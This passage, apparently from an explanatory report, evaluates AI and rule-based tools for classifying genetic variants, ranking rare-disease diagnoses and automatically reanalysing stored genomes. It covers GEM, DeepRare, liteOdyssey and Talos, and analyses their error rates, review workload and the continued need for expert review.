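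Overlap may not explain the whole difference, because uncertain variants are also harder to classify. Among ClinVar variants with known classes, 84% of the pathogenic ones had a severe effect on the gene, such as cutting the protein short, compared with 0.2% of the benign ones, so a very simple rule would separate most of them. Among the uncertain variants, which are the ones laboratories need help with, 87% had a moderate effect, and most of these were missense changes.

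The model called 168 of the 671 variants pathogenic, including 9 that ENIGMA had rated benign. Without review, those 9 would have been reported as pathogenic. That error rate of about 5% is more than ten times the 0.37% review threshold in the earlier surgery example, and a pathogenic *BRCA1* result can lead to surgery. Only one of the model's 443 benign calls was wrong, but a sample of that size is compatible with an error rate of about 1%.

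When Nizamuddin and colleagues applied the model to 40,894 uncertain ClinVar variants, it moved 47% to the pathogenic side and 22% to the benign side. They attribute the high pathogenic share to the kind of patient who gets tested. But ENIGMA had rated three-quarters of the 671 variants benign, and when laboratories reclassify uncertain variants, they usually downgrade them. The team recommends using the results to choose variants for expert review, not to reclassify them.

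A fairer test would use answers that did not exist when the developers built the model. Rastogi, Brenner and Ioannidis (2025) describe an ongoing contest that does this. Developers submit predictions for all missense variants by a deadline, and the organisers score them on variants added to databases afterwards.

### How often do qualified laboratories disagree?

Software can't match every expert, because experts disagree among themselves. Mitev gathers several studies in which qualified laboratories applied the ACMG/AMP criteria to the same variants. Laboratories agreed on the exact class 66% of the time in a study of nine laboratories, 72–76% in another study, and 54% in a third. A platform that disagrees with one laboratory on 30% of variants therefore isn't necessarily wrong about all of them.

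By that measure, the better commercial platforms perform much like another laboratory. But disagreements that could change a patient's care matter more, and in the 54% study they affected only 11% of the variants. The seven platforms had serious mismatches, including missed variants, on 8% to 38% of the Spanish variants. Most of the platforms did worse than 11%, though the comparison is loose because the variants differed and the Spanish ones were all harmful.

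Laboratories can also settle many disagreements by sharing evidence. For instance, one may have tested a patient's relatives, while the other has seen the variant in several healthy people. Software can't use family data until someone supplies it.

Mitev, whose company sells classification software, proposes sorting disagreements into six categories, only one of which counts as a fault in the software. Another covers evidence that the software never had, such as a family study. The categories help developers decide what to fix, but a missed diagnosis harms the patient just as much when missing data caused it. Laboratories comparing products should therefore count every serious disagreement, whatever the cause.

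### Which uncertain variants belong in a report?

Automated classification leaves many variants uncertain, so laboratories need a policy on what to tell patients. About a third of reports from multigene tests contain at least one variant of uncertain significance (VUS). Reporting a VUS can worry patients and lead to inappropriate treatment if a doctor reads it as a diagnosis. But leaving it out may mean that nobody tests the relatives whose DNA would show whether the variant causes disease.

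Mighton and colleagues wrote the current voluntary guidance for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), whose board approved it in March 2026. For a patient with symptoms, it recommends reporting a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) if the gene could explain them. For someone without symptoms, such as a healthy person in a screening programme, it generally recommends leaving the VUS out. The recommendations differ because the odds before testing differ. For example, a rare variant in a heart-disease gene is more likely to be harmful in a person with heart disease than in a healthy volunteer.

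As an exception, a laboratory may report a strongly suspicious VUS in someone whose partner carries a known harmful variant in the same gene, because their child could inherit both. It may also report a suspicious VUS in a newborn who has a harmful variant on the other copy of the gene, provided another test can confirm the disease. People tested this way need counselling and must have agreed to receive uncertain results.

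The guidance also encourages laboratories to divide uncertain variants into low, middle and high groups, since their chance of being harmful ranges from about 10% to 90%. Doctors could then concentrate on the high group, and laboratories might leave the low group out of some reports, such as those for most inherited cancer tests. This could particularly help patients from under-studied ancestries, who receive more uncertain results.

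In a survey of 828 people, mostly clinicians and laboratory staff, a majority supported every proposal except one to stop reporting uncertain chromosome changes unrelated to a patient's symptoms or family history, which 46% supported. The 36 respondents from patient groups generally wanted more uncertain results reported than the professionals did.

Software could sort variants into the three groups from their points, but a low total may only mean that evidence is missing. A variant with only 1 point, for rarity, would rise to 5, the top of the uncertain range, if the parents' DNA showed that it was new in the child. A laboratory that automatically drops low-scoring variants could therefore miss the cause of the disease. Deciding what to report also requires the patient's symptoms, family history and reason for testing, which doctors do not always send.

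### AI in tumour laboratories

Tumour laboratories classify variants differently because they want to know whether a change drives the cancer and whether a drug can target it. Their scale runs from benign to oncogenic (cancer-causing) and also uses points.

*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) introduces HemaGuide, which uses a large language model to interpret variants and draft treatment recommendations for blood cancers. In a test on 70 missense variants, grouped as benign, uncertain or oncogenic, HemaGuide matched the expert classification for 56 and rated no oncogenic variant as benign.

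The published accuracy figures imply that about 33 of the 70 variants were oncogenic. HemaGuide rated four of these uncertain, and it rated about six other variants oncogenic that the experts did not. Finding no dangerous downgrades among 33 is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

One patient had a rare leukaemia that had resisted several treatments. HemaGuide gave a *BRAF* variant in this case 9 points, enough to classify it as likely oncogenic. This triggered a literature search, which found a trial of two drugs that block the affected pathway. The resulting recommendation matched the one made by the hospital's tumour board, the panel of specialists who decide on treatment. HemaGuide typically takes 39 seconds to process a case.

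Zoller and colleagues also tested the system's recommendations on 555 past cases from a second German hospital. Two blood-cancer specialists scored each recommendation for drugs, treatment aim and dosing, and 82% were close enough to the tumour board's decision to count as a match. More than half of the rest proposed a different treatment that guidelines also allow. The remaining disagreements made up about 8% of all cases. The team also checked 664 cases for drugs or clinical facts that the system had invented, and found them in two.

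In a one-month trial with new patients, HemaGuide wrote its recommendations the day before the board met, and the board did not see them. HemaGuide and the board agreed in 53 of 64 cases (83%), after the team had excluded 28 of the original 92. The trial shows that the system can work at the speed of a clinic, but it did not test what would happen to patients if doctors followed the recommendations.

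A drafted report is easier to check if each statement cites a source that supports it. Citations supported about 95% of the claims from the University of Michigan's TPO-Agent, compared with 65% for a conventional AI approach. At those rates, a report with 20 claims would have about one unsupported claim instead of seven. An expert would still have to find that claim and check whether the supported ones are relevant to the patient.

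AI might also help laboratories decide which tests to run. In lung cancer, a rapid test for changes in the gene *EGFR* can identify patients who may benefit from a targeted drug before full sequencing is complete. An 80-case study looked at using AI to defer some of these rapid tests. Even with no errors in 80 cases, the true error rate could be nearly 4%. The approach was also less reliable for gene fusions, in which parts of two genes join together. HemaGuide's variant test did not include fusions or extra and missing stretches of DNA. Some fusions determine which drug a patient should get, so laboratories have good reason to keep having an expert review them.

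## Do algorithms find the cause of a rare disease better than experts?

After a laboratory lists a patient's suspicious variants, someone has to decide which of them, if any, explains the illness. Ranking software orders the possible answers from most to least likely. Some systems start from the DNA and rank the patient's variants or genes. Others start from the symptoms and rank diseases, often before anyone has ordered a genetic test. Developers report accuracy in the same terms for both, but naming a disease from symptoms is harder because there are thousands of possible diseases.

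### How the software orders the candidates

Fabric GEM, the commercial system that De La Vega and colleagues tested, ranks genes. For each gene, it compares the explanation that the patient's variants damage the gene and cause the illness with the explanation that they do neither.

GEM estimates the damage to a gene from prediction scores and existing ClinVar classifications. It also accounts for the patient's sex and ancestry and for how the disease is inherited, giving little weight to one damaged copy of a gene if the disease requires two. It places the patient's symptoms, coded as Human Phenotype Ontology terms, on a network of related terms and genes, and passes support from each term to those linked to it. A gene can therefore gain support from a symptom that only resembles those recorded for its disease.

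GEM's score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the likelihoods of the first and second explanations. A score of 1 means the first is ten times as likely as the second, and 2 means a hundred times. A score below zero is evidence against the gene.

In this invented example, each gene starts with odds of 1 to 100, and each kind of evidence multiplies them.

| Gene | Damage | Inheritance | Symptoms | Final odds | Score |
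|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fairly damaging variant, new in the child; disease fits | ×25 | ×2 | ×40 | 20 to 1 | 1.3 |
| B: very damaging variant, new in the child; disease doesn't fit | ×200 | ×2 | ×0.05 | 0.2 to 1 | −0.7 |
| C: very damaging variant in one copy; disease fits but needs two | ×200 | ×0.01 | ×40 | 0.8 to 1 | −0.1 |

The least damaging variant ranks first. But if the counsellor leaves out the symptoms that point to gene A, that gene's multiplier falls from ×40 to ×1, its score drops to −0.3, and gene C moves above it.

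### What a top-1 or top-5 score means

A top-1 score is the share of cases in which the right answer comes first on the list, and a top-5 score is the share in which it is among the first five. If a system has a top-5 score of 80%, a doctor who checks the first five candidates for each patient will come across the right one for four patients in five, but can't tell from the score which patients are the exceptions.

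Developers usually calculate these scores only on patients who have a diagnosis, and many patients never get one. Suppose 1,000 patients have their genomes read and 400 of them have a cause that current methods can find. Software with a top-1 score of 90% ranks the true cause first for 360 of them. For the other 640 patients, the top candidate is wrong. Unless the software also flags weak candidates, an analyst opening a new case can therefore expect the top candidate to be correct only 36% of the time.

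### Early tests on solved cases

GEM's main test used 119 children, mostly newborns in intensive care, whom a San Diego hospital had already diagnosed. GEM ranked the causal gene first or second in over 90% of cases and listed a median of three genes per case for review. It did about as well with symptom terms that software had extracted from the clinic notes as with terms that clinicians had chosen. Leaving out the parents' DNA made no difference to the ranking. GEM also ranked the causal change first in 17 of 20 cases caused by large structural changes in the DNA, which earlier ranking tools handled poorly.

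*Evaluation of an automated genome interpretation model for rare disease* (2023) describes how the laboratory company Baylor Genetics tested its own model on 180 solved exomes. The model ranked the reported variants in its top ten for 174 patients. It did better when the laboratory had sequenced both parents (121 of 123) than when it had only the patient's DNA (53 of 57). Some of the poorer results came from incomplete symptom descriptions or from variants that the earlier software had not called. The laboratory then used the model on 334 consecutive clinical cases to estimate the diagnostic yield of the new workflow. This test was closer to real work because nobody knew the answers in advance, but diagnoses that both the software and the analysts missed would not show up in the yield.

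Tests on solved cases can't show that software beats the experts who solved them, because the experts' answers are the reference standard. These tests also leave out the patients whom the experts failed to diagnose, who most need better software. Evidence that software does better than experts has to come from unsolved cases, such as those of the 18 patients for whom an OpenAI model proposed diagnoses that specialists then confirmed, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026).

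A blinded contest in 2021 came closer to a fair test. The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI), which sets challenges for prediction software, gave 16 teams the genomes of 30 families from the Rare Genomes Project, an American research study, along with terms describing their symptoms. Analysts had solved 14 of the cases, but the teams did not know which or how many. The organisers chose causal variants that public databases did not yet list as harmful, so software couldn't look up the answer.

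The best entry had 13 of the 14 known causes in its top five, and the next four teams had 12, 10, 10 and 9. Teams seldom agreed on the top five, and some had people review their lists. The contest also led to diagnoses for two of the 16 unsolved families, which is better evidence of an advantage over the original analysts than any of the 14 cases that had already been solved.

These results support reading a shorter list first. An analyst using Baylor's model would find the reported variant among the first ten candidates in about 97% of solvable cases, and would find the other six variants by reading further down the list. In the CAGI contest, an analyst who stopped after five candidates would have missed one diagnosis with the best software and five with the fifth-placed team's. A laboratory therefore has to test its own software on its own cases before deciding how far down the list to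 read.

The results don't support skipping review when the top candidate is strong. Even if GEM had ranked the right gene first in all 119 cases, its error rate could still be as high as 2.5% by the rule of three, far above the 0.37% threshold in the earlier surgery example. De La Vega and colleagues, some of whom worked for GEM's maker, describe its scores as guidance for a geneticist's review.

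### DeepRare against five physicians

DeepRare, a system from Shanghai, uses a large language model to run more than 40 specialised tools. It accepts clinic notes, coded symptoms and genetic results, and returns a ranked list of diseases with references. Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested it on nine collections of cases in *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, 2026). In tests that combined several kinds of data, it named the right disease first in 69.1% of 168 cases, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser, a widely used ranking tool.

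DeepRare was also tested against five physicians, each with more than ten years' experience. The Next Web's *How an AI system beat experienced doctors at diagnosing rare diseases* reports that its first suggestion was right in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the physicians. With more suggestions allowed, DeepRare scored 79% and the physicians 66%. Particle.news' *DeepRare AI Improves Rare-Disease Diagnosis in Nature Study* puts the number of cases at 163, and the first-suggestion percentages are consistent with 105 correct diagnoses for DeepRare and 89 for the physicians.

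Counting only first suggestions, the two sides differ by 16 cases. If their results are treated as independent, the difference could range from about zero to 20 percentage points, though a case-by-case comparison would probably narrow that range.

The gap is also hard to interpret because The Next Web's account does not mention whether the physicians saw genetic results or could look anything up. Other studies suggest that genetic results would matter more. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), adding a shortlist of suspicious variants to the records of 147 patients raised the top-1 score of the RareSeek-R1 system from 33% to 77%. Outside sources seem to help doctors much less. In *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2025),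 50 specialists named the right disease first in 40.7% of cases from memory and 44.7% with outside help. The gap shows a real advantage for the software if both sides had the same information, but genetic results could account for all of it if only DeepRare had them.

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains that a third number from the DeepRare study, 95.4%, is the accuracy of the references that DeepRare cites, which ten specialists rated on 180 cases. The number is easy to misread as diagnostic accuracy or as doctors' approval of the diagnoses, but a wrong diagnosis can have accurate references.

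DeepRare's accuracy also varies widely with the patients and the input. In a rival team's tests at three Chinese hospitals, DeepRare listed the right disease in its top five for about 32%, 37% and 63% of patients. The team attributes part of the shortfall to errors in turning clinic notes into coded symptoms, and to information the codes leave out. Their own system read the full notes, and its top-five accuracy at one hospital fell from 67% to 35% when they restricted it to coded symptoms.

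In the comparison with physicians, more than a third of DeepRare's first suggestions were wrong, and for about a fifth of the patients the correct disease was missing even when the test allowed more suggestions. A doctor can use the list to consider diseases that might not otherwise come to mind, but has to keep searching when none of them fits. More than 600 medical institutions have registered to use the system since July 2025.

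### liteOdyssey and the hardest patients

Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, describe liteOdyssey, a system that gives an ordinary language model a written diagnostic procedure and access to public databases. The procedure is to start from the most specific symptoms, list candidate genes, build the case for and against each disease, and search again if something remains unexplained. The team tried successive versions on 50 cases, and clinicians decided which changes to keep.

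liteOdyssey ranked the correct disease first in 59.3% of 1,243 published cases, compared with 26.5% for the same language model without liteOdyssey's procedure or databases. The gain was nearly the same for diseases absent from the 50 development cases. These results show that the procedure and databases help a language model, but the test did not compare liteOdyssey with doctors.

The team measured how much each addition improved the model on one set of 370 cases. The plain model scored 34%, a better prompt raised that to 37%, database access to 45%, and the full procedure to 56%. DeepRare's reported scores on the same cases were 39.5% without its library of 67,795 solved cases and between 51.6% and 56.0% with it. Some of DeepRare's accuracy therefore seems to come from the cases of earlier patients with similar diseases, and there may be no such patients for the rarest disorders.

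Real patients were much harder to diagnose. Nguyen and colleagues tested liteOdyssey on 515 people whom the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for patients whom ordinary care has failed to diagnose, had eventually diagnosed. It ranked the right disease first in 20.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% for the baseline, and in the top five in 31.8%. For the other two-thirds or so, none of the top five candidates was correct, so experts would still have to search from scratch. The network's experts had diagnosed every patient in the test, but they had more information than the description given to the software.

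### When doctors work with the software

Mao and colleagues' system, PhenoBrain, ranks diseases from coded symptoms and uses no genetic data. On 75 hospital cases, its top three included the right disease 61.3% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the specialists with outside help. The top-10 figures, 81.3% and 52.4%, overstate the software's advantage because the specialists gave fewer than three diagnoses per case on average. Physicians had also picked out the symptom terms by hand, and PhenoBrain ranked only the diseases that each hospital department treats. Without that restriction, its top-three score was 58.7%.

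The PhenoBrain software did far better than the specialists in paediatrics (93% to 65%) but worse in cardiology (40% to 58%), with only 15 cases in each field. It did badly on all five patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement. The diagnosis depends on signs that a neurologist infers from the examination, and the notes did not state these signs explicitly.

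When the team merged the specialists' lists with PhenoBrain's, the top-3 score rose to 76.8%. This was a simulation, so no doctor had to choose between conflicting suggestions. The result still supports having the expert write down a diagnosis before seeing the software's list, because two independent lists cover more diseases than one.

Yang and colleagues had nine physicians diagnose 110 patients from their records without any outside tools. Two weeks later, the physicians read the same records again, this time with the reasoning produced by the software RareSeek-R1. The software alone ranked the correct disease first in 58.2% of cases.

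| Physicians | Right at first suggestion, alone | With RareSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three junior | 37.6% | 54.5% |
| Three middle-ranking | 47.9% | 59.7% |
| Three senior | 57.6% | 67.0% |

Every group improved with the software, but some of the gain may have come from seeing the same record twice, since no group re-read the cases without the software. The junior physicians would have done slightly better by copying the software's answer every time. That small difference could be chance, but it suggests that their corrections did no more good than harm. The senior physicians, using the software, scored about nine points higher than the software alone. A senior physician's review of a ranked diagnosis is therefore likely to be more useful than a junior physician's.

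A randomised trial avoids the problem of the second look. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 84 physicians from 28 hospitals and gave each five cases from their own specialty. They randomly assigned the physicians to use either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR, the system that outscored DeepRare at the three Chinese hospitals. Among the 76 who finished, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher with RaDaR. This is the strongest evidence here that software improves doctors' diagnoses, but the participants were general paediatricians, neurologists and internists, not geneticists with a genome to interpret. Taking part in a study about rare diseases also gave them a hint to consider one, which they wouldn't get in a busy clinic.

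The same team looked back at 113 patients and found that, for 61% of them, RaDaR had listed the right disease before doctors first recorded suspecting it. The average lead was just under two months. But RaDaR could list up to ten diseases at each visit, and patients had made an average of 4.5 visits before anyone suspected the disease. So a doctor might have had more than 40 suggestions to consider for each patient, many of them repeats.

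*RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, is the largest comparison, with 23 physicians and 1,287 cases. The system combines the answers of several language models. Both RareLens alone and physicians who used it did better than physicians without it. The team adds that good collaboration takes more than showing doctors the system's output.

RareLens also includes a model that flags, at a patient's first visit, whether they may have a rare disease. In the test data, 82% of the patients it flagged had a rare disease, but so did about 27% of all the patients. If the share were 5%, which is closer to that in the general population, only about 39% of the flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. The other flagged patients would be healthy or have common illnesses, and would be investigated for a rare disease they don't have.

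### The wrong candidate that ends the search

The most harmful ranking error is a plausible but wrong candidate, such as a damaging variant in a gene whose known disease roughly matches the patient's symptoms. An analyst who accepts it stops looking for the real cause, relatives may be tested for the wrong variant, and nobody reopens the case because it is considered solved.

The Pittsburgh boy's case could have gone this way if his father's DNA had not ruled out one of the two variants the software tagged "most likely".

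Plausible candidates are often wrong. When De La Vega and colleagues ran GEM on 14 unsolved cases, it produced one new diagnosis, found nothing in ten cases and, in the other three, proposed candidates that reviewers rejected. With a sample this small, the true share of cases with rejected candidates could be anywhere from about 5% to 50%. In Moushib and colleagues' immune-disorder study, only one of 14 strong candidates explained a patient's illness.

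liteOdyssey's results point the same way. Physicians who didn't know which system had produced each list scored a sample of those for the Undiagnosed Diseases Network patients. Weighted to the whole group, about 41% contained the exact diagnosis or something very close, and 13% contained nothing close. The remaining 46% fell in between, with suggestions that were related to the true disease but wrong. A doctor is more likely to accept a near miss than an absurd suggestion.

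All these figures count only wrong candidates that someone recognised as wrong. Wrong candidates that an analyst accepts are much harder to count, because they go into the records as diagnoses.

A laboratory could measure the rate directly by deleting the causal variant from the data of solved cases and counting how often analysts report one of the remaining candidates as the cause. It would have to mix the altered cases with ordinary ones so that the analysts don't know which ones were altered.

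## How much expert work does automated reanalysis leave?

More than half of patients with a suspected genetic disease get no diagnosis from their first exome or genome test. Searching their stored data again, which is called reanalysis, can still lead to a diagnosis years later without a new blood sample. Software can now do this every month for thousands of patients, but an expert still has to judge whatever it finds.

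### Why an old negative result can become solvable

Reanalysing a patient's genomic data can lead to a new diagnosis because the evidence about genetic variants changes. The main catalogue of genetic diseases gains about 200 entries a year, and ClinVar holds more than four million submitted classifications, according to *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* (Best, Fehlberg and colleagues, 2024). A variant in a gene that nobody had linked to disease in 2019 might explain a child's seizures in 2022. Newer software can also detect kinds of variant that were left out of the first analysis, and children develop symptoms that they didn't have when they were tested. The paper cites a pooled analysis of 29 studies in which reanalysis, typically after about two years, diagnosed 10% of previously undiagnosed patients.

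*A Novel Approach to Interrogating Whole Genome Sequencing Data* reports that in Northern Ireland, 23 of the 27 diagnoses from the slower second search were in genes missing from the approved lists staff had used in the first search.

New evidence can also undo a finding, for instance when a variant thought to be harmful turns out to be common in healthy people. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes 440 patients at Boston Children's Hospital whose doctors had requested reanalysis. The testing laboratory changed 76 of the reports, and 12 of those changes downgraded or removed a variant.

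### Why laboratories rarely look again by hand

Australian laboratories ran more than 25,000 new genomic tests for rare disease between 2018 and 2021 but only 950 reanalyses, mostly at a doctor's request. The seven laboratories that Best and colleagues audited had no formal reanalysis policy and charged between 200 and 425 Australian dollars per reanalysis. Staff ranked a shortage of people as the main barrier, ahead of cost. None of the Dutch academic centres in *Reanalysis of whole-exome sequencing (WES) data of children with neurodevelopmental disorders* routinely reanalysed all its negative exomes, and two blamed a lack of capacity.

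American hospitals often send their sequencing to a commercial laboratory, which keeps the DNA data while the hospital keeps the record of the patient's changing symptoms. The laboratory may offer only one free reanalysis, so the doctor has to guess when to use it. At Boston Children's, notes mentioned reanalysis for 4,975 patients, but only 15% of them had received it. White, non-Hispanic patients were more likely than others to have had a reanalysis that their doctor requested (9% against 5%). A system that automatically reanalyzes every stored genome doesn't depend on which families ask for it.

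### How Talos makes its short list

The open-source tool Talos comes from Australian and American research groups working with Microsoft. It relies mainly on fixed rules, but some of the scores it uses come from machine learning.

Talos first annotates every stored variant with facts that seldom change, such as how common it is and what it does to the protein. At each monthly run, it adds the latest evidence from two public sources. ClinVar supplies classifications of individual variants, and PanelApp Australia supplies experts' ratings of how strongly each gene is linked to a disease, along with how that disease is inherited. By default, Talos considers only genes rated green, the top rating.

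Next, a set of rules based on the ACMG/AMP criteria selects variants that a laboratory would probably report. One rule uses AlphaMissense. According to the developers' documentation, *Talos*, the rule's cut-off was 0.564 until a May 2026 update let laboratories choose their own. Under the calibration described earlier, a variant with a score of 0.564 earns no points, so a stricter cut-off should save analysts some unnecessary reviews.

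Talos then checks inheritance. If a disease requires two damaged copies of a gene and the patient has only one, Talos discards the variant. With both parents' DNA, it can also determine whether a variant is new in the child, or whether two variants in the same gene came from different parents. If the laboratory has recorded the patient's symptoms, Talos can compare them with those of the disease.

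Finally, Talos compares the results with earlier runs and shows analysts only variants whose evidence has changed. Suppose a child has a new variant in a gene that PanelApp rates amber, one step below green. The variant stays off the list until June, when experts upgrade the gene to green. An analyst sees it that month and decides whether it fits the child's illness. It does not appear again in July unless there is more evidence.

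### How many variants people have to read

*Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale* (2026) describes a test of Talos on 1,089 people whose data had already been analysed by experts. When Talos had both parents' DNA, it found 90% of the known diagnoses and returned an average of 1.3 variants per case. Microsoft's *Talos*, written by members of the team, says the 90% comes from a group of critically ill Australian children. In American families whose earlier tests had found nothing, Talos recovered 47 of 54 diagnoses, or 87%. Both percentages cover only the kinds of diagnosis Talos looks for.

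The team then ran Talos on 4,735 undiagnosed Australians and made 241 diagnoses, a yield of 5.1%. Three people received two diagnoses each. Accredited laboratories confirmed every variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

Most of the work comes at the start. About 92% of the diagnoses, or 222, came from a group's first run. If this group also averaged 1.3 variants per case, the first run would have produced about 6,200 variants for analysts to review, or roughly 28 for each of those diagnoses. The true ratio was probably higher, because most of these patients had no parental DNA on file, which Talos uses to rule variants out.

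After that, the load falls to one variant per 200 cases a month, or about 24 for the whole cohort. At five minutes each, the average first-review time recorded at Boston Children's, this takes about two hours a month. The later runs led to about 19 diagnoses over 28 months. If all 4,735 people had been enrolled throughout, analysts would have reviewed about 660 variants, or 35 per diagnosis. Each diagnosis therefore takes about as many reviews as before, but the work is spread out in small monthly amounts.

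The sources of the 241 diagnoses help explain the drop. New links between genes and diseases accounted for 78, and new evidence about particular variants for 54. The other 109 came from better analysis, such as looking for missing stretches of DNA or dropping an overly narrow symptom filter. A laboratory gets most of the benefit of better analysis the first time it reruns its archive with the improved methods.

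Monthly runs speed up diagnosis. On average, patients were diagnosed 32 days after new evidence appeared in a public database. The computing cost is only about $11 to annotate 1,000 genomes, plus a few cents per group for each monthly run.

### What a short list leaves out

Talos's developers accepted missing some diagnoses to keep the list short. Many of the misses in the Australian test were variants in recessive diseases that ClinVar did not yet list as harmful. Human analysts had recognised them by working out that the patient's two variants were on different copies of the gene, or by using evidence from laboratory experiments.

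Talos can flag some of these missed variants later, once another laboratory reports them to ClinVar. But it isn't designed to discover new disease genes, and it doesn't look for short repeated sequences that have grown too long or for mosaic variants, which are present in only some of the body's cells. For now, monthly runs won't help patients whose illness has one of these causes.

Exomiser, the ranking tool that Northern Ireland used, searches more broadly than Talos and returns a long list. In a direct comparison, the two tools found about the same share of diagnoses if analysts read Exomiser's whole list. Talos found more if they read only Exomiser's top five variants, and its lead was larger if they read only the first. The tools also found different variants, so Microsoft recommends using both.

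Strict filters can also shorten an Exomiser list. In *Efficient reinterpretation of rare disease cases using Exomiser* (2024), Vestito, Jacobsen and colleagues ran it on 24,015 unsolved cases from the 100,000 Genomes Project, and the filters left 725 candidates. Clinical experts accepted 463 as diagnoses, left 153 as uncertain and rejected 109 as false variant calls. By contrast, RENEW, a Mayo Clinic tool described in *Semiautomated approach focused on new genomic information* (2024), gave specialists more than five variants per case to review. Boston Children's used a neural network to choose its candidates.

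| Reanalysis | Unsolved cases | Variants reviewed | Diagnoses | Yield | Variants per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Genomes Project, Exomiser with strict filters | 24,015 | 725 | 463 | 1.9% | 1.6 |
| Boston Children's, neural network | 2,144 | 310 | 33 judged likely | 1.5% | 9 |
| Talos, first run | 4,735 | about 6,200 (estimate) | about 222 | 4.7% | 28 |
| Northern Ireland, Exomiser's top five | 378 | about 1,890 | 27 | 7.1% | 70 |
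| Mayo Clinic, RENEW | 1,066 | 5,741 | 67, of which 63 putative | 6.3% | 86 |

The two searches with the shortest lists also had the lowest yields. The patients and the standard for a diagnosis differed between searches, so the table can't show how much yield a laboratory loses for each variant it doesn't review. The figure of 725 candidates in the first row understates the work, because Vestito and colleagues describe the manual interpretation as extensive.

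One rule meant to reduce the expert work in reanalysis flags a variant if it looks damaging and if the match between its gene and the patient's symptoms has improved markedly since the last run. In a test on 37 patients whose diagnoses had depended on recently discovered disease genes, the rule and Exomiser's automatic classification together found 82% of the diagnoses, and 88% of the variants they flagged were correct. Without the classification step, the rule cut the typical list from 30 variants to one or two.

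The 88% precision would not hold in an ordinary archive, because every patient in the test had a diagnosis to find. The rule raised about four false candidates among the 37 patients. At that rate, 1,000 unsolved cases would produce about 110 false candidates. If 20 of those cases had a diagnosis that could be found, the rule would find about 16, so only about one candidate in eight would be correct. The list would still be short enough to review, but an analyst relying on the 88% figure would expect far too many of the candidates to be correct.

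### The Victorian laboratory's rules

Victorian Clinical Genetics Services (VCGS), in Melbourne, was the first Australian laboratory to offer reanalysis with Talos. According to VCGS's *Automated reanalysis using Talos*, the laboratory reruns the data of undiagnosed patients tested since 2019 every month, including those tested before birth. It excludes tests for a single known variant and carrier screening for couples.

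The reanalysis covers only the original reason for testing, and the laboratory does not report incidental findings. If an analyst finds something, the laboratory discusses it with the referring team before issuing an amended report. Reanalysis is free, and patients are included unless they opt out through their referring doctor.

The free monthly run uses new scientific findings but only the symptoms recorded at the time of the original test. If a child has since developed seizures, someone has to notice, and the doctor has to request a manual reanalysis and pay a fee. Missing symptoms could matter for some patients. When Rockowitz and colleagues removed groups of related symptoms from patients' records, their neural network's scores for the correct variants fell by about 10%.

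The service also excludes patients who already have a diagnosis, so it won't detect a wrong diagnosis, even if later evidence has weakened the case for it.

### The work after a variant is flagged

Boston Children's Hospital timed its reviews, which few other projects have done. It had arranged for its commercial laboratory to return patients' raw data so it could run its own central search. Rockowitz and colleagues trained a neural network on variants that laboratories had reported, using 43 features such as rarity, inheritance and fit with symptoms. They applied it to 2,144 patients with no reported variant or no usable record of one.

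Filters left 62,637 variants, and the network flagged 310 of them in 253 patients. A bioinformatician spent an average of five minutes on each and kept 57. The bioinformatician rejected more than half of the 310 because the disease linked to the gene did not match the patient's symptoms, although the network had already taken symptoms into account. A second reviewer spent about three minutes on each of the 57 and kept 45, in 42 patients. Nine of the 12 rejected variants were already in the patients' medical records. Staff then took about 20 minutes per patient to write a report for the doctor.

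This comes to about 43 hours of central staff time, or just over a minute for each of the 2,144 patients. The doctors judged that the variants probably explained the illness in 33 of the 42 patients, so each likely diagnosis took about 78 minutes of staff time. RENEW's specialists got through a much longer list in 32 hours because they spent only about 20 seconds on each variant, so the number of variants on a list is a poor guide to how long it takes to read. Their review took about half an hour per diagnosis, though nearly all of those diagnoses still needed confirming.

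The 43 hours don't include the doctors' work, which was harder to complete. In 24 of the 42 cases, the hospital had to find a new doctor because the original one had left. Someone then had to reach the family, find a laboratory that could confirm the variant and, in some cases, get an insurer to pay. Of the 33 patients with a likely cause, five could not be reached and two had died. For another five, research studies had already identified the variant, but only three had received the result. When Rockowitz and colleagues published, one patient had received a report of a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant, five had received reports of uncertain variants that might help their care, and 15 were still waiting.

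*Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis* reports that Australian staff feared reanalysis would add to already long waits for genetics appointments. The hospital's experience supports that concern. Better software can shorten the search, but each likely diagnosis it finds creates work for a clinic.

In testing, the neural network found 83% of the pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants that the laboratory had reported, but only 32% of the uncertain ones. Rockowitz and colleagues plan to make it more sensitive, which will give the reviewers more to review.

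### A language model and 376 unsolved cases

Another team at Boston Children's, working with Harvard University and OpenAI, tried a less restricted search. Their study appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2026, and OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the method. The team gave a general-purpose language model, o3 Deep Research, a file on each of 376 patients whom specialists had failed to diagnose. Each file contained coded symptoms, sometimes a doctor's notes, and a filtered table of variants, usually with data from both parents. The model could search the scientific literature and had to propose and justify the most plausible genetic explanation.

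At least two people reviewed each candidate and settled disagreements by consensus. The team counted a diagnosis only if the variant was pathogenic or likely pathogenic, an accredited laboratory had confirmed it, and the family had received the result. Eighteen patients met this standard, a yield of 4.8%.

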